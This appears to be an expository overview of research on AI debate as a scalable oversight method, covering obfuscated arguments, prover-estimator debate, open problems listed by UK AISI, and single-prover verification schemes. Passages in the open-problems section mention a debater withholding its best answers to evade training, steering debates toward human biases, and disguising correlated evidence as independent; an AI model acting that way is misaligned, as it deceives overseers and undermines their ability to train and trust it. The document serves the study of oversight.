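In general, Bob can calculate probabilities for his choice that give him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim whenever Alice's claim is false. Over d levels, his chance of following the error to the bottom is at least 1/ρᵈ, so repeating the debate on the order of ρᵈ log n times will almost certainly expose her. For the evidence-based argument in the table, ρᵈ is 4,096, while there are almost three million claims at the bottom.

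The guarantee is also stronger than in prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question instead of on average, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. Bob no longer needs a strategy designed for a particular Alice, which should make training more stable.

A proof in which every step matters still takes as much work as before. If Bob picks a random half each time, he reaches the one wrong step with probability 1/T and has to repeat the debate about T log n times. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound suggesting that no choice of rules will fix this while human judgment remains a black box. They conclude that further progress requires giving up that assumption.

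### Does this solve the original problem?

In June 2025, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the version that preceded the correction. Beth Barnes, one of the two researchers who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, replied that the technical work was impressive but didn't solve the examples in the original post. Barnes also didn't think it should change people's minds much about how serious the problem was.

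Barnes's reason was that it had always been possible to reject suspicious arguments, but difficult to accept the honest ones that look just like them. Suppose N is prime and Alice truthfully says that it has no factor in any of a thousand intervals. Her argument is just as delicate as the liar's, so a protocol that requires stability will reject it or give her almost no reward. She has to find a different argument, such as a primality test.

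Barnes understood the 2025 definition to rule out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs all its steps. Under the corrected definition, such a proof is stable with ρ = q, so the theorem applies to it. But the calculation above suggests that this makes little practical difference, because the honest payoff is so small.

Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment and said the team wanted datasets designed to reveal obfuscation and more experiments with people. Irving thought later debate experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, was less ready to concede and argued that the result should change the minds of people who hadn't realised that obfuscation only threatens the acceptance of honest arguments. Pfau also asked whether Barnes's real worry was that the small circuits for Bob might exist but be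 impractical to find.

Barnes saw two reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because an honest debater usually has a compact, stable argument available. The honest side in the physics debates, for example, might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might distinguish arguments in which the debaters would know where any flaw was from arguments in which they wouldn't. The honest side could then win with a long and delicate argument if it understood the subject well enough to go straight to any error.

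Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes the two have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee fails.

### What researchers still want to know

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, sets out ten open problems about debate in its research agenda. Several of those in its *Computational Complexity Theory* concern the size of the estimator. One is whether any of the factors in the bound can be removed, and another is whether the existence proof needs its exponential-time procedure. The estimator also needs somewhat more computing power than the prover, and the institute asks for protocols that work without this advantage.

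The list was written for the old definition of stability, and one of its questions is whether a better definition exists. The correction and the protocol of Li and colleagues answer part of that question. Another question is how to handle an argument that is mostly stable but has a few delicate points. For instance, a debater may have to explain what the question under debate means before giving evidence, and a mistake in that explanation ruins everything that follows. The existing theorems assume that everyone knows where such points are.

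Other problems are about making arguments stable. In computing, error correction can make a fragile calculation reliable by repeating parts of it and taking a majority vote. UK AISI asks for a similar method for arguments in ordinary language. This would require knowing when pieces of evidence are independent, since ten reports based on the same faulty dataset count as only one piece of evidence. An AI system could make a claim look well supported by presenting related evidence as independent.

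The institute also wants to bring back counterarguments, which Bob can't make in prover-estimator debate, and to reduce the accuracy Alice needs when deciding which sub-claim to pursue. The theorems don't cover two further problems. A debater may hold back its best answers so that training never reinforces them, or steer the debate towards questions where people are predictably biased.

### Can the judge do without the opponent?

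If an honest Bob is efficient, the judge can run Bob's strategy instead of listening to a second debater. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that this turns a debate into an argument with a single prover. They needed the result to study whether someone can check an AI system's conclusion without seeing the confidential data behind it.

The reduction combines the judge and the honest Bob into one verifier. Alice sends her messages to the verifier, which computes Bob's replies and then gives the judge's verdict. She wins if her claim is true, because an honest Alice can beat every opponent, and loses if it is false, because the honest Bob can beat every dishonest Alice.

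The verifier now has to do Bob's work as well as the judge's. In doubly-efficient debate with cross-examination, the verifier's running time rises from O(l log T) to about O(T log T), which is enough to run the whole procedure M. The second debater therefore saves the judge work but doesn't make any new questions solvable in polynomial time. The reduction doesn't cover the original debate game, where an honest Bob may need more than polynomial time. It also doesn't seem to apply directly to prover-estimator debate, because the theorem there provides a different Bob for each Alice instead of a single Bob who beats every Alice.

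In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for ways to keep the judge's work small with only one prover. They point out that debate needs two equally capable systems, at least one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. But Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that a single prover can't make every computation that uses an oracle checkable with little computation. If the result depends on every oracle answer, the verifier has to check them all.

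Their main solution is to require robustness, meaning that the result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample, and needs only O(1/ε) oracle questions against cheating provers with limited computing power. But for a proof with T essential steps, ε must be below 1/T, so this bound is again no better than checking every step. Chen and colleagues give a second protocol that needs just one oracle question and no robustness, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. One can convert a database into such a polynomial, so this protocol suits databases better than human judgment.

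A small experiment in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) shows how much work such checking currently takes. It tested a single-prover protocol on circuits that take a majority vote over many partial views of a handwritten digit. On the largest circuits, the verifier did less work than it would have needed to evaluate the circuit directly, but the prover did about 60 times as much. The paper acknowledges that the verifier could also have estimated the majority without a prover, by sampling about as many views itself.

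Chiesa and colleagues offer another way to avoid both the opponent and the robustness requirement. The oracle digitally signs each answer, and the prover shows that it holds correctly signed answers that lead to the claimed result. The verifier's work then grows only with the logarithm of T, even if every step matters. But the prover still has to collect an answer to every oracle question in the computation, so a human oracle may have to judge and sign as many as T answers.
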